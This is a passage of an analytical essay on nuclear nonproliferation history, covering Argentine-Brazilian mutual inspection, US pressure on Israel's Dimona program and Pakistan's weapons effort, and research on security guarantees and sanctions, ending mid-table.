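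Argentina and Brazil first settled their dispute over the river and opened their plants to each other, largely for their own reasons. They later accepted IAEA inspection more because of the suppliers, since the United States, Canada and Germany would not lift their export controls in return for bilateral inspection alone. Both governments also gave up less than Park or Chiang did. Neither urgently feared invasion by the other, so ending the rivalry removed most of the limited security case for a bomb.

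This makes ABACC hard to copy, although people who propose mutual inspection elsewhere, including for AI, often cite it. Its directors told Dunlap that ABACC had required compatible technical systems, political and military confidence, and a willingness to accept strict inspection. One of them, Orpet Peixoto, thought parts of the model might work in the Middle East, while Fernández doubted it would take hold outside South America. No other pair of countries has created a similar agency.

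### Whether the inspectors are too friendly

ABACC says using nuclear industry employees as inspectors makes inspections more effective, because they know the equipment well. It also creates a conflict of interest, because an inspector's employer may depend on good relations with the industry across the border, and both industries benefit from a clean report. In the 1980s some American and European observers feared that the two countries would build a bomb together, and mutual inspection alone would be a weak defence against that.

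Rivalry was supposed to keep the inspectors from being lenient, since each country had a strong reason to catch the other cheating. That incentive has weakened as relations have improved. The secretariat has also become close to the organisations it inspects. In 2024 its leaders attended the launch of a Brazilian submarine and ceremonies for naval officials in charge of nuclear safety and technology. Attending these events does not make the inspectors lenient, but a suspicious outsider would want another check on their work.

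ABACC has reported no diversion, and for 2024 it again found no evidence that either country had broken the agreement. That record is more convincing because the IAEA, whose inspectors come from many countries, measures the same material and draws its own conclusions.

### The Additional Protocol

Neither agency's routine inspections are designed to find a secret plant. The IAEA's Additional Protocol gives inspectors more information and access to more places so that they can look for undeclared work. South Korea was bringing the protocol into force when it disclosed its old experiments, but Argentina and Brazil have long refused to accept it.

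Brazilian officials object to the protocol. They argue that the nuclear powers have not kept their own promise to disarm, and they worry about exposing naval technology. Some former ABACC officials also fear that the protocol would make their agency irrelevant, as they think it did to Euratom. They believe that a system built on trust should not send inspectors to look for lies, and that ABACC could take wipe samples more widely instead. Wider sampling might expose hidden activity near sites inspectors already visit, but it would do much less to find a plant elsewhere.

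In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group accepted the Quadripartite Agreement as an alternative to the Additional Protocol when members consider selling enrichment or reprocessing technology. This protected Argentina and Brazil from losing access to that technology for refusing the protocol. It was a political compromise, because the agreement does not give inspectors the protocol's wider powers. The IAEA's fact sheet on Brazil, updated in March 2026, still lists this 1994 agreement as the one in force.

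### Fuel for Brazil's submarine

Brazil's navy never gave up on building a nuclear submarine. In 2009 Brazil hoped to have one in service by 2021, but it is still working on it. According to Army Recognition's *Brazil wants 3 nuclear submarines to cut response time*, the submarine program has cost close to 40 billion reais since 2008 and needed another billion in 2026 to avoid disruption.

Submarine fuel is hard to safeguard because it spends years inside a reactor that inspectors cannot visit at sea. Article 13 of the Quadripartite Agreement is somewhat stricter than the usual IAEA exemption for naval fuel because it requires "special procedures" for as long as the fuel is used for propulsion. Brazil confirmed this reading in a working paper submitted to the United Nations, but no one has yet used such procedures.

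Brazil told the IAEA in December 2021 that it wanted to negotiate them (IAEA, 2024), and the Arms Control Association's *Brazil, IAEA in Nuclear Submarine Negotiations* (2022) reports that talks began the following May. At the 2026 NPT review conference, Brazil said it had consulted both agencies regularly since then. It promised that the submarine would carry only conventional weapons and use low-enriched uranium (below 20 percent). Brazil is developing this fuel at home, whereas South Korea plans to import its own.

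The Federation of American Scientists' *Prospects for Safeguarding Brazil's Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* (2017) warned that nuclear-powered submarines would blur the line between states with nuclear weapons and states without them. Ian Stewart of the James Martin Center, an American non-proliferation institute, argued in The Rio Times that a country with a military nuclear program should have the Additional Protocol. The newspaper reported that Brazil might accept special arrangements for the submarine through ABACC, but that its foreign ministry was determined not to accept the protocol.

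Argentina has no comparable project, and the gap between the two programs is growing. This could further strain an agency built for two roughly equal partners, especially if only one accepted the protocol. NoticiasNet's *El Gobierno busca renovar su acuerdo nuclear con Estados Unidos* (2026) reports that Argentina also hopes to renew its nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States by the end of the year. For now, the shared system still works. On 3 November 2026, officials from both countries, ABACC and the IAEA held the 24th meeting of the committee that oversees the Quadripartite Agreement in Rio de Janeiro. Ten new Argentine inspectors had begun training in Buenos Aires a week earlier.

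## Israel and Pakistan, where American pressure failed

The United States also tried to keep Israel and Pakistan from building nuclear weapons. It used many of the methods that had worked in South Korea and Taiwan, including threats to cut aid, inspections and pressure on foreign suppliers. Israel nevertheless assembled its first nuclear devices in 1967, and Pakistan tested its own in 1998. The methods alone therefore cannot explain why South Korea and Taiwan gave up their programs.

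### Kennedy's demands over Dimona

Israel built its reactor at Dimona, in the Negev desert, under a secret 1957 agreement with France. American intelligence discovered the site in late 1960 and estimated in January 1963 that the reactor could produce enough plutonium for one or two weapons a year. That April President John F. Kennedy asked Israel to let American scientists inspect Dimona every six months.

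According to documents published by the National Security Archive (2019), the interval between visits was based on how often the reactor's fuel might be changed. State Department officials estimated that operators would change it about every two years for research, but about every six months to produce weapons-grade plutonium. Scientists who visited once a year could therefore miss an entire load of fuel.

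Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion avoided the request for weeks by writing to Kennedy about Israel's security. He compared Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, to Hitler and asked for a joint American-Soviet guarantee, then for a security agreement with the United States alone. Kennedy had told Israel's foreign minister, Golda Meir, in December 1962 that the United States would support Israel if it was invaded. He would not turn that promise into a formal guarantee because it would damage American relations with the Arab states.

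Robert Komer, Kennedy's adviser on the Middle East, thought Israel would go ahead with a nuclear program unless it got a security guarantee. The State Department suggested offering security assurances to Israel and Egypt in return for a freeze on nuclear weapons and missiles, but Nasser resisted inspections. A guarantee might not have satisfied Ben-Gurion, who had said that no guarantee or alliance could protect Israel without enough strength of its own.

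Kennedy then warned in a letter that American support for Israel could be "seriously jeopardized" if Washington could not get reliable information about Dimona. Ben-Gurion resigned in June, before the American ambassador could deliver the final version, so his successor, Levi Eshkol, received it in July. On 19 August Eshkol accepted regular visits in principle but did not agree to two a year. A senior State Department official suggested that Kennedy answer as if Eshkol had conceded everything, and Kennedy's friendly reply did not mention their differences.

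Kennedy's threat won some access to the reactor. But France had supplied the reactor and its fuel, and sold Israel most of its combat aircraft, so the United States could not stop the program by withholding American goods.

### What the visitors missed

American scientists visited Dimona about once a year from 1964 to 1969. According to *How Israel Deceived the U.S. and Built the Bomb* (Cohen and Burr, 2025), Israeli staff spent weeks preparing for each visit. They hid a six-storey underground reprocessing plant, disguised other equipment and described Dimona as a training centre for a future nuclear power industry. The director told the 1965 team that the used fuel would probably go back to France, but Israel never returned any.

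Israel finished the underground plant by 1965 and began producing weapons-grade plutonium in 1966. That year the American scientists acknowledged a "bare possibility" that the reactor had produced about 3 kilograms of plutonium since their last visit, half the amount in the Nagasaki bomb. In April 1967 another team reported that Dimona had no reprocessing plant, either finished or under construction. About a month later, as war with its Arab neighbours approached, Israel assembled two or three nuclear devices.

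The visits were much weaker than the inspections Argentina and Brazil later accepted. The US Atomic Energy Commission did not want to send its regular safeguards inspectors, because other countries might then suspect them of spying. It acknowledged that scientists without access to Dimona's internal records could not account for the nuclear material or rule out military use. Even so, according to a study reprinted by the Jewish Virtual Library, Eshkol told colleagues he was afraid the visiting Americans would find the plant and expose him as a liar.

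American officials also failed to use their own intelligence reports. In December 1960 a government committee reported that Dimona would include a plant for separating plutonium (Burr and Cohen 2024, *1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons*), but later estimates left the question open. In March 1967 the State Department's intelligence chief passed on a claim from sources in Tel Aviv that Israel had finished such a plant or soon would, and could assemble weapons within six to eight weeks. Historians do not know whether anyone told the team that visited Dimona in April about this claim.

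### The Phantom sale

The United States had more leverage in 1968. France had stopped selling combat aircraft to Israel during the 1967 war, and Israel wanted 50 American F-4 Phantoms. Officials in the State and Defense Departments planned to ask Israel to sign the NPT in exchange.

President Lyndon Johnson was under pressure to approve the sale without conditions. In a recorded conversation that June, he complained that Senator Stuart Symington had threatened to kill a bill on arms sales unless Israel got the Phantoms. He also suggested that he had long since decided to provide them. Eight years later Symington sponsored the law that the United States used to cut off aid to Pakistan over its nuclear program.

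On 28 October Eshkol sent word that he understood the sale was not linked to the NPT, according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Israel to the Department of State* (1968). The next day Paul Warnke, the assistant secretary of defence who would lead the talks, asked his superior whether American negotiators could impose any political conditions (*Memorandum From the Assistant Secretary of Defense for International Security Affairs (Warnke)*). According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Telephone Conversation*, from about 1 November, Secretary of State Dean Rusk told the defence secretary, Clark Clifford, that President Johnson was "strongly opposed to twisting arms" over the nuclear issue and did not want it linked to the aircraft.

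On 5 November Warnke nonetheless gave the Israeli ambassador, Yitzhak Rabin, a draft agreement under which Israel would sign the NPT, forgo nuclear weapons and strategic missiles, and accept inspections. Rabin asked whether it was official American policy to withhold the Phantoms unless Israel accepted these conditions. "That would be my recommendation," Warnke replied, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. Three days later Rabin formally refused, saying that Israel had come to buy aircraft and would not "mortgage the sovereignty" of the country to get them, according to the department's *Memorandum of Conversation* for that session.

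According to the National Security Archive's *The Battle over the NPT*, the talks ended after Israeli representatives appealed to the White House and Clifford told Warnke to drop the agreement. Israel only repeated its promise not to be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons into the Middle East and agreed not to carry them on American aircraft. Rabin argued that a country had not introduced a nuclear weapon until it had tested one. Warnke pointed out that the United States had used the Hiroshima bomb without testing it first. In the letters that completed the sale, each side kept its own definition of "introduce".

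The CIA had told Johnson that summer that Israel could already make nuclear weapons, but Rusk and Warnke did not know this. The CIA's assessment may be one reason Johnson saw little point in using the aircraft as leverage.

### The Nixon–Meir understanding

The Phantoms had not yet arrived when Richard Nixon became president in January 1969, so Washington could still have delayed them. In *DOD's Paul Warnke Warned in Early 1969*, Burr and Cohen (2014) describe a debate about this inside the new administration. The State Department wanted to start with persuasion and get tougher if Israel did not respond, while Pentagon officials wanted to press harder from the start. In July David Packard, the deputy defence secretary, wrote that failing to apply pressure would involve the United States in a "conspiracy with Israel".

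Nixon refused to use the aircraft as leverage. Henry Kissinger, then the national security adviser, had considered doing so but also saw secrecy as an acceptable fallback. He wrote that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". When Packard and a State Department colleague questioned Rabin on 29 July, they had nothing to threaten him with.

Nixon met alone with Meir, by then prime minister, on 26 September. Historians have found no written record of what they agreed. Later documents in the National Security Archive's *Israel Crosses the Threshold* (2006) suggest that Meir promised not to test or announce a weapon, and that in return Nixon stopped pressing Israel. In February 1970 Rabin told Kissinger that Israel did not intend to sign the NPT. The White House then ended the visits to Dimona.

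The practical argument for Nixon's policy was that an open Israeli arsenal could have pushed Arab governments to seek their own weapons or Soviet protection. Israel has still not acknowledged having nuclear weapons. But under the understanding, the United States accepted the bomb as long as it stayed hidden. Neither Johnson nor Nixon was willing to make a serious threat to withhold the Phantoms, so it is unknown how Israel would have responded to one. By 1968 such a threat would have had to get Israel to give up weapons it could already assemble, which is harder than stopping an unfinished program.

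### Combat aircraft for Pakistan

Prime Minister Zulfikar Ali Bhutto started Pakistan's weapons program in 1972, after India had defeated Pakistan in war and helped East Pakistan become independent as Bangladesh. India's nuclear test in 1974 made the program more urgent. Like South Korea, Pakistan turned to France for a reprocessing plant.

American officials objected late to Pakistan's planned reprocessing plant. In February, *Demarche to Pakistan on Nuclear Fuel Reprocessing* (Atherton, 1976) urged the State Department to put its concerns on record before the IAEA considered safeguards for the plant. *Letter from Ford to Bhutto, 19 March 1976* (Ford, 1976) said that a sensitive plant under national control would make others think Pakistan might later use it for weapons. France had delivered the plans for the plant the day before. Bhutto's reply, *Letter from Bhutto to Ford, 30 March 1976*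 (Bhutto, 1976), insisted that Pakistan's program was peaceful and that safeguards covered all its plants.

That summer Kissinger, now secretary of state, looked for something to offer Bhutto. In 1975, after Washington lifted a ten-year arms embargo, Pakistan had asked about buying A-7 attack aircraft. Elliott and Oakley (1976) describe Kissinger's plan in *Kissinger's Interim Decisions Regarding Pakistan's Nuclear Acquisition*. France would sell Pakistan reactors immediately but postpone the reprocessing plant for 15 to 25 years and then share ownership of it. The United States would help finance the reactors and offer the A-7s. If Bhutto refused, Washington would withhold only the A-7s and keep delivering other arms.

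Elliott and Oakley, two National Security Council aides, doubted that either the reward or the penalty was large enough, because Pakistan wanted to match India's nuclear capability. Atherton told Kissinger that Bhutto could also buy aircraft from Britain or France, according to a State Department meeting record reprinted in the blog post *Bhutto & the bomb (Kissinger and Bhutto Standoff)* (2021). Atherton recommended putting the whole military supply relationship at stake.

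Kissinger took the offer to Bhutto in Lahore in August but did not get a clear answer. On 11 September he told Pakistan's ambassador that he could not tell whether he had received "a gentlemanly putoff". He had the impression that Bhutto might cancel if France moved first, while France was waiting for Bhutto. *The Pakistan Nuclear Reprocessing Issue* (1976), the State Department's record of the September meeting, has Kissinger saying that the Democrats would want to make a horrible example of somebody if they won the presidential election. Popular accounts often have him threatening to make a "horrible example" of Bhutto himself.

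### Bhutto's counteroffer

In early 1977 Henry Byroade, the American ambassador in Pakistan, thought the offer had gone wrong because press coverage of Kissinger's visit had publicly tied the aircraft to the plant for the first time. According to Byroade's *Telegram From the Embassy in Pakistan to the Department of State*, Bhutto said he could not risk being accused of trading Pakistan's long-term security for a few aircraft that would wear out. Bhutto had told Pakistanis that the plant was about national security and prestige, and buying it was popular.

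Bhutto proposed to keep the French contract but accept almost any extra safeguards the United States could devise. Washington never seriously considered the proposal. At the September meeting Kissinger had told Pakistan's ambassador that a country with a reprocessing plant could always repudiate its promises. American officials had made the same argument about South Korea.

Byroade took the proposal as a sign that Bhutto would give up his nuclear option to avoid a confrontation, as long as he could do it quietly after the March 1977 election. He was probably too optimistic, because by 1976 Pakistan had also started a secret enrichment program, which safeguards on the French plant would not have covered.

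Byroade's other advice dealt more directly with Pakistan's motive. He urged Washington to look more favourably on Pakistan's proposals at the United Nations for security guarantees to states without nuclear weapons and a nuclear-free zone in South Asia. The United States had shown little interest in either. It had also reacted mildly to India's test, and a few months later Kissinger visited New Delhi and acknowledged India's leading position in the region. Pakistan had belonged to American-led alliances since the 1950s, but these were directed against communist states. When Pakistan fought India in 1965, Washington cut off arms to both sides.

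### From the French plant to centrifuges

General Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq overthrew Bhutto in July 1977 and kept the French contract. That September the Carter administration stopped new economic aid. France, also uneasy, proposed changing the plant so that it would not produce pure plutonium. Pakistan refused, and France withdrew in 1978. Having blocked the plant, the United States resumed aid.

By then the plant was no longer Pakistan's best route to a bomb. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had worked for a Dutch contractor in the European enrichment industry, had come home at the end of 1975 with centrifuge designs and the names of suppliers. Pakistan bought parts from many companies in Europe and North America and assembled the centrifuges at Kahuta, near Islamabad. Existing export controls often did not cover these parts, and it was much harder for governments to block thousands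 of ordinary-looking components than one large, recognisable reprocessing plant.

In April 1979 Carter cut off aid again, this time over enrichment. He used the Symington Amendment of 1976, which barred most aid to countries that imported enrichment technology without strict safeguards. The penalty was small because the United States was giving Pakistan little military aid.

France's refusal probably delayed Pakistan's plutonium program by many years, but Pakistan still built a bomb through a second route that its suppliers had not yet learned to block.

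### The war in Afghanistan

The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, eight months after the cut-off. The United States now needed Pakistan as a base for arming the Afghan resistance. Carter offered $400 million over two years, which Zia dismissed as "peanuts". In 1981 Ronald Reagan's administration agreed on $3.2 billion over six years, about $530 million a year, split between economic and military aid. Pakistan could also buy 40 F-16 fighters. Congress suspended the Symington Amendment for Pakistan to allow the aid.

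Reagan's officials argued that conventional arms would make Pakistan feel secure enough to do without a bomb. The United States now had far more aid to withdraw than in 1976, but Zia knew that Washington would be reluctant to do so during the war in Afghanistan. In September 1984 Reagan asked Zia not to enrich uranium above 5 percent, a level suitable for reactor fuel. Pakistan later exceeded that limit.

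In 1985 Congress passed the Pressler Amendment, which allowed aid to Pakistan to continue only if the president certified each year that the country did not possess a nuclear explosive device and that the aid would reduce the risk of its getting one. The amendment helped keep aid going, because senators adopted it in place of a stricter proposal, though it later became known as a sanction. The first condition still allowed Pakistan to make all the parts of a bomb, as long as it left them unassembled.

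Reagan and then George H. W. Bush signed the certifications through 1989, although American intelligence agencies were increasingly worried. In 1987 American agents arrested a Pakistani-born businessman who was trying to buy special steel for centrifuges. A separate law required the United States to cut off aid in such cases. Reagan found that Pakistan had broken it, but waived the penalty in January 1988 on national security grounds.

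### The 1990 cut-off and the 1998 tests

The last Soviet troops left Afghanistan in February 1989. In October 1990 Bush declined to certify that Pakistan had no nuclear device, and the aid, worth more than half a billion dollars a year, stopped. Washington also withheld F-16s for which Pakistan had paid about $650 million.

The cut-off did not make Pakistan give up what it had built, and it left Washington with less to threaten Pakistan with. It also increased Pakistani resentment, because American presidents had tolerated much of the same work while they needed Pakistan's help.

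India tested nuclear weapons on 11 and 13 May 1998. President Bill Clinton urged Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, not to respond, and American officials offered to seek the repeal of the Pressler Amendment and resolve the dispute over the F-16s. They did not promise to defend Pakistan against India. Sharif also faced strong public and military pressure to match India, and Pakistan tested its own weapons on 28 and 30 May.

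### When the United States had leverage

| Episode | What Washington could withhold | How believable the threat was | Protection offered | Competing American priorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel, 1963 | Political support and some aid, but not the reactor or its fuel | Enough to win limited visits | A private assurance, without a formal guarantee | Relations with Arab states, domestic politics |
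| Israel, 1968–69 | 50 Phantoms that France would not replace | Very little, since two presidents had ruled it out | Arms, but no treaty | Israel's conventional strength, domestic politics |
| Pakistan, 1976–79 | A-7s and modest aid | Believable, and Carter twice stopped aid | None against India | Few until the Soviet invasion |
| Pakistan, 1981–89 | Large-scale aid and F-16s | Weak while the Afghan war lasted | Arms, but no promise against India | The war in Afghanistan |
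| Pakistan, 1990–98 | Aid and the undelivered F-16s | Carried out in 1990 | None against India | Few |

The United States was most willing to press Israel and Pakistan when they depended on it least. Kennedy confronted Israel while France was its main supplier, and Carter cut aid to Pakistan when it was receiving little. When the two countries later depended more on American arms, Johnson, Nixon and Reagan wanted to use the relationships for other purposes. By the time Bush stopped aid to Pakistan in 1990, it had the means to make a bomb.

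Earlier or firmer pressure might still have failed. Israeli leaders remembered the Holocaust, and Pakistan had lost more than half its population when Bangladesh became independent. Both governments believed their country's survival was at stake and that no outsider would reliably defend it. Taiwan's leaders had similar fears but gave way to the United States, which could threaten their electricity supply and their main source of arms. Washington never put a comparable choice to Israel or Pakistan before they could build a bomb.

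## Which levers mattered across the cases

The table below compares the five countries with Israel, Pakistan and West Germany. West Germany is included because it had more American protection than any of the others and was still interested in nuclear weapons. The last column covers the period from the first serious outside pressure to a lasting result, so for South Korea it ends with Chun's closures, although Park had cancelled the French plant within a year.

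| Case | Main motive | Main levers | American guarantee | Supply denial | Verification | Years to a lasting result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Doubts about American protection | Threat to reactor credits, warnings about the alliance, later reassurance | Treaty, shaken by troop cuts | Present | IAEA and American monitoring | 6 (1975–81) |
| Taiwan | Fear of China | Threats to reactor fuel and wider American support | Treaty until 1980, then none | Present | IAEA, American visits, a CIA informant | 15 (1973–88) |
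| Sweden | Soviet threat | Party opposition, cheap American fuel, arms sales | None that Sweden knew of | Partial | IAEA, under the NPT | 8 (1960–68) |
| Argentina and Brazil | Rivalry, military projects, status | River settlement, mutual inspection, access to technology | None that either relied on | Present, but both enriched uranium at home | ABACC and IAEA | About 15 (mid-1970s to 1991) |
| West Germany | Soviet threat, equality with Britain and France | Sovereignty in return for a pledge, talk of withdrawing troops, a shared nuclear force | Treaty, troops and American nuclear weapons | Mostly absent | International safeguards, under the NPT | 15 (1954–69) |
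| Israel | Survival | A warning from Kennedy, then arms sales without conditions | No formal guarantee | Absent, since France supplied the reactor | Brief visits by American scientists | No result |
| Pakistan | Fear of India | Offers of aircraft, cuts in aid | None against India | Stopped the French plant but not the centrifuges | None at the enrichment plant | No result |

Suppliers refused South Korea, Taiwan, Argentina and Brazil something their programs needed, and Swedish planners had to work around American export controls from the start. Most of these programs therefore faced supply denial before they ended. West Germany is the best candidate for a nonproliferation success without supply denial, because it built its own enrichment and reprocessing plants and never built a bomb.

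The effect of verification is harder to judge. Inspectors had good access where programs ended and poor access where they continued, but governments tend to accept thorough inspection after they have decided to stop. Taiwan is the only case where outside access, including through an informant, clearly helped end the program.

These cases differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered. Political scientists have tried to address this problem by comparing many more countries or by studying one in detail.

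### Guarantees and what makes an ally believe them

The usual argument for guarantees is that a protected state has less need of its own bomb. Bleek and Lorber (2013) tested this in *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation* with a statistical analysis of many countries and a case study of South Korea from the late 1960s to the mid-1980s. They concluded that guarantees significantly reduce a state's tendency to seek nuclear weapons. Neil Narang found that a protected state is less likely to pursue a weapon, and spends less on defence, when its nuclear-armed ally makes a more precise promise and supports it with permanent institutions.

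Simple counts give less reason to think that alliances keep states from seeking nuclear weapons. Lanoszka (2018) notes in *Atomic Assurance* that of the 30 or so states that have at least considered nuclear weapons since 1945, more than half were aligned with the United States. By the 1970s, five of 14 NATO allies had considered them, compared with one of seven members of the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact. He also describes the statistical research as mixed. One analysis found that an alliance with a major power makes a state less likely to consider or acquire nuclear weapons. Another found that states with and without a nuclear-armed protector were about equally likely to have a weapons program, though protectors did discourage allies from going further. A third group of researchers tested how well such results hold up and found a weak link between alliances and restraint.

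This may be partly because allies find some guarantees more believable than others. Dan Reiter's *Security Commitments and Nuclear Proliferation* distinguishes alliances from the stationing of foreign nuclear weapons or troops on an ally's soil. Reiter points out that an ally can fear both abandonment and entrapment, which means being dragged into an unwanted war by its protector, so it may refuse some kinds of protection, especially foreign nuclear weapons. His results favour troops, which are also central to Lanoszka's theory.

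Lanoszka argues that allies judge a nuclear guarantee mainly by the conventional forces stationed with them, because treaties are vague and nobody can enforce them. A large withdrawal without the ally's agreement can lead the ally to start a weapons program even if the treaty stays the same. He tested this with archival studies of West Germany, Japan and South Korea. South Korea fits the argument best. Park began his program after the United States withdrew a division in the early 1970s, and his successors did not restart it when American nuclear weapons left in 1991 but the troops stayed.

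Carter's plan is a less clean test because it would have removed nuclear weapons as well as ground troops. In mid-1977 a South Korean nuclear scientist close to the weapons program told the American ambassador that the United States could prevent a Korean bomb by giving the country the same "nuclear umbrella" as Japan. This baffled the ambassador, because South Korea already had a treaty and American nuclear weapons on its soil, but the scientist evidently did not feel protected by them.

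Lanoszka is more pessimistic about stopping a program after it has begun, because a protector that threatens to withdraw more troops confirms the fear that started the program. He thinks economic and technological dependence gives the protector better leverage. This matches how the United States used reactor credits to press South Korea and reactor fuel to press Taiwan.

### West Germany and the threat of abandonment

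By contrast, Gerzhoy (2015) argues in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* that threatening to abandon an ally can stop it from seeking nuclear weapons if it depends heavily on its protector's forces. The protector must also promise to stay if the ally complies. In his account, a government in danger can never be sure what its protector will do in ten or twenty years, so it may want both a guarantee and a bomb. By his count, 12 of the 27 states under American protection during the Cold War explored or pursued nuclear weapons.

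West Germany is his main case. In 1954 it promised not to make nuclear weapons on its own territory, as part of the settlement that ended the allied occupation and brought it into NATO. *The Long Shadow of the Past* (2024) describes how Chancellor Konrad Adenauer soon wanted equality with Britain and France and a say in NATO's nuclear strategy, since a war would probably be fought on German soil. A 1955 NATO exercise simulated such a war, with more than five million West German casualties. Press reports then suggested that the United States was planning large troop withdrawals, and the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 increased doubts that the United States would risk its own cities to defend Europe.

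By December 1957 West Germany had quietly joined France and Italy in a project to develop nuclear weapons, the only such joint project it is known to have entered. The work would have taken place outside West Germany, so it did not break the letter of the 1954 promise. Charles de Gaulle cancelled the project in June 1958, soon after he returned to power in France.

American pressure became more explicit under Kennedy. In September 1962 he told the British defence minister, Peter Thorneycroft, that if West Germany began a weapons program the United States would have to reconsider keeping forces in Europe and "might even have to 'haul out'". The Wilson Center's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty and the German Nuclear Question* includes Thorneycroft's record of the conversation. Kennedy also supported an inducement, a nuclear force called the Multilateral Force that NATO members would run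 together. He told the Soviet foreign minister that one of its purposes was to make the Germans less likely to press for their own weapons.

Miller (2016), in *Article Review 50*, found Gerzhoy's account of the West German case convincing but noted that it does not specify how many troops or how much consultation an ally needs before it feels assured. West German interest in weapons revived when the Johnson administration dropped the Multilateral Force, so troops alone may not have been enough. Miller also asked why an ally would start a program if it could foresee the threat of punishment, and answered that before the 1970s the United States had no reputation for punishing allies over nuclear weapons.

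Lanoszka doubts that American threats decided the matter and gives more weight to domestic politics. West Germany's dispute over the NPT supports his view. The Wilson Center's *The Federal Republic of Germany and the NPT, 1967-1969* describes a coalition government split between Franz Josef Strauss, the finance minister, who vowed to fight the treaty, and Willy Brandt, the foreign minister, who wanted to sign it to make his policy of détente credible. Brandt became chancellor after the election of September 1969, and West Germany signed within two months, though it did not ratify the treaty until 1975.

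In September 1968 Swidbert Schnippenkötter, West Germany's disarmament commissioner, predicted that the harm from refusing to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty would be "objectively low" and that refusal would cause "a certain annoyance" among American Democrats. He opposed the treaty, so he had a reason to play down the risks. But he is unlikely to have written this if he expected the United States to abandon West Germany.

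There may also have been little to stop in West Germany. American intelligence reported in June 1963 that it had no indications of West German plans for an independent weapon. Three years later, according to the National Security Archive, it estimated that the country could produce enough material for one within two years, but that was a judgement about capability. In 1969 French officials warned Britain of secret West German reprocessing, and British analysts investigated for months and found no evidence. Bollfrass argues in *Strategic Gossip* that some political scientists have exaggerated West German ambitions by combining Adenauer's intentions in the 1950s with the nuclear industry the country had a decade later.

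The West German case gives Gerzhoy weaker support than Taiwan does. Kennedy's remark shows what he was willing to consider, but he made it to a British minister, so it isn't evidence that he threatened West Germany. American troops also remained there in large numbers throughout, and West Germany may have lost interest in a bomb because it was still protected, without anyone having to threaten it.

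### Weak allies and strong ones

In *Nuclear Politics* (2016), Debs and Monteiro use a formal model and 16 case studies to try to explain when a protector should threaten and when it should reassure. In their theory, a state acquires nuclear weapons only if it has the willingness and the opportunity. It is willing if the extra security is worth more than the program costs. It has the opportunity if its enemies cannot credibly threaten to attack the program before it produces a bomb.

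An ally's protection reduces a state's need for a bomb, but it can also give a weapons program time to succeed by making a preventive attack more dangerous for the state's enemies. Debs and Monteiro find that no weak state without a powerful protector has ever acquired nuclear weapons.

Threats of abandonment therefore work only against allies that are weaker than their enemies, as Taiwan was against China, because such allies could not safely finish a bomb on their own. Stronger allies could, so a protector has to offer them more protection instead. Israel was stronger than its neighbours, which it had defeated in 1967. This suggests that withholding Phantom jets in 1968 might not have worked even if Johnson had been willing to try.

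Debs and Monteiro's theory does not fit West Germany well. Miller points out that West Germany's only serious threat also threatened the United States, which gave it perhaps the strongest commitment in American history, so under the theory West Germany should have had no interest in a bomb. Their category of "sticks" is also very broad. It includes inspections, sanctions and limits on nuclear supplies, all backed by the threat to withdraw support, so evidence that sticks worked in a given case cannot show that threats would have worked without the limits on supplies.

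### Sanctions and the states that never tested them

In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), Miller finds that since the late 1970s, when Congress passed laws that made American penalties more credible, sanctions have discouraged states from starting nuclear weapons programs but have not stopped programs already under way. Pakistan fits this pattern because its enrichment program had begun before the United States cut aid in 1979 and 1990. Reviewers in an H-Diplo/ISSF discussion of Miller's later book found the evidence for sanctions persuasive from the mid-1970s onwards.

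This success is easy to miss because of a selection effect. Suppose 30 governments consider a weapons program and the threat of sanctions deters 25 of them. The five most determined go ahead, the United States sanctions them, and one gives in. Sanctions, threatened or imposed, have stopped 26 of the 30 governments, or 87 percent, but a historian who counts only the sanctioned states will report that they worked in one case out of five, or 20 percent.

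However, nobody can observe the 25. Miller relies partly on the drop in new programs after the late 1970s, but most countries had also joined the NPT by then. Lanoszka adds that the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan quietly, so it is unclear how many other governments learned from their example.

Civil nuclear power may make sanctions more effective. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, found that states with nuclear energy programs are no more likely than others to seek or acquire weapons. Their plants attract inspectors and intelligence agencies, and their industries, like Taiwan's, have more to lose from sanctions. For sanctions to work, a state must also believe that they will end if it complies. Miller (2019) therefore recommended that governments make sanctions relief prompt and meaningful, for example with export credits.

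Research on guarantees has a selection problem of its own. The United States usually promises protection to countries that already face a serious enemy, which are also the countries most likely to want a bomb. Gerzhoy's figures imply that 44 percent of protected states explored or pursued nuclear weapons, but the share might have been higher without protection. A simple comparison with unprotected states, many of which have no dangerous neighbour, will make guarantees look less useful than they are.

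Causation can also run in reverse. Phillips argues in *Securing guarantees* that a state's pursuit of nuclear weapons can strengthen a great power's commitment to it. A dataset would then show a guarantee and a weapons program together, although the program came first.

With so few cases, it also matters how researchers classify each one. Bollfrass found that major studies disagree about whether West Germany ever pursued nuclear weapons. The dates Lanoszka reproduces from a widely used dataset include no weapons program for West Germany and put the start of South Korea's in 1959, though the CIA's account begins in 1972. Lanoszka calls some of the dates debatable.

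### When a government continues

Debs and Monteiro's comparison of benefits and costs can be extended to include guarantees and punishments. A government continues its program if

v(1 − g) > c + pL

Here v is the value the government places on having a weapon, and g is the share of that value, between 0 and 1, that a guarantee replaces. The cost of the program is c, the chance of punishment is p, and L is what the government would lose if punished.

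As an illustration in arbitrary units, suppose a weapon is worth 100 to the government and an ally's guarantee replaces half of that, so the weapon adds only 50. The program costs 20, and there is an even chance that the ally will find out and withdraw its protection, worth 50, along with reactor credits and trade worth another 30. L is therefore 80, and the right-hand side is 20 + 0.5 × 80 = 60. Since 50 is less than 60, the government stops the program.

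Now suppose the ally withdraws many of its troops, and the government decides that the guarantee replaces only a fifth of a weapon's value. The weapon now adds 80. The protection is also worth less, so the government would lose only 20, instead of 50, if the ally removed it. L falls to 50 and the right-hand side to 45, and the government continues its program. Doubt about the ally has both increased the reward for building a bomb and reduced the penalty. In this example, even certain punishment would not stop the program.

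| Illustrative situation | Value a weapon adds, v(1 − g) | Program cost, c | Chance of punishment, p | Loss if punished, L | c + pL | Result |
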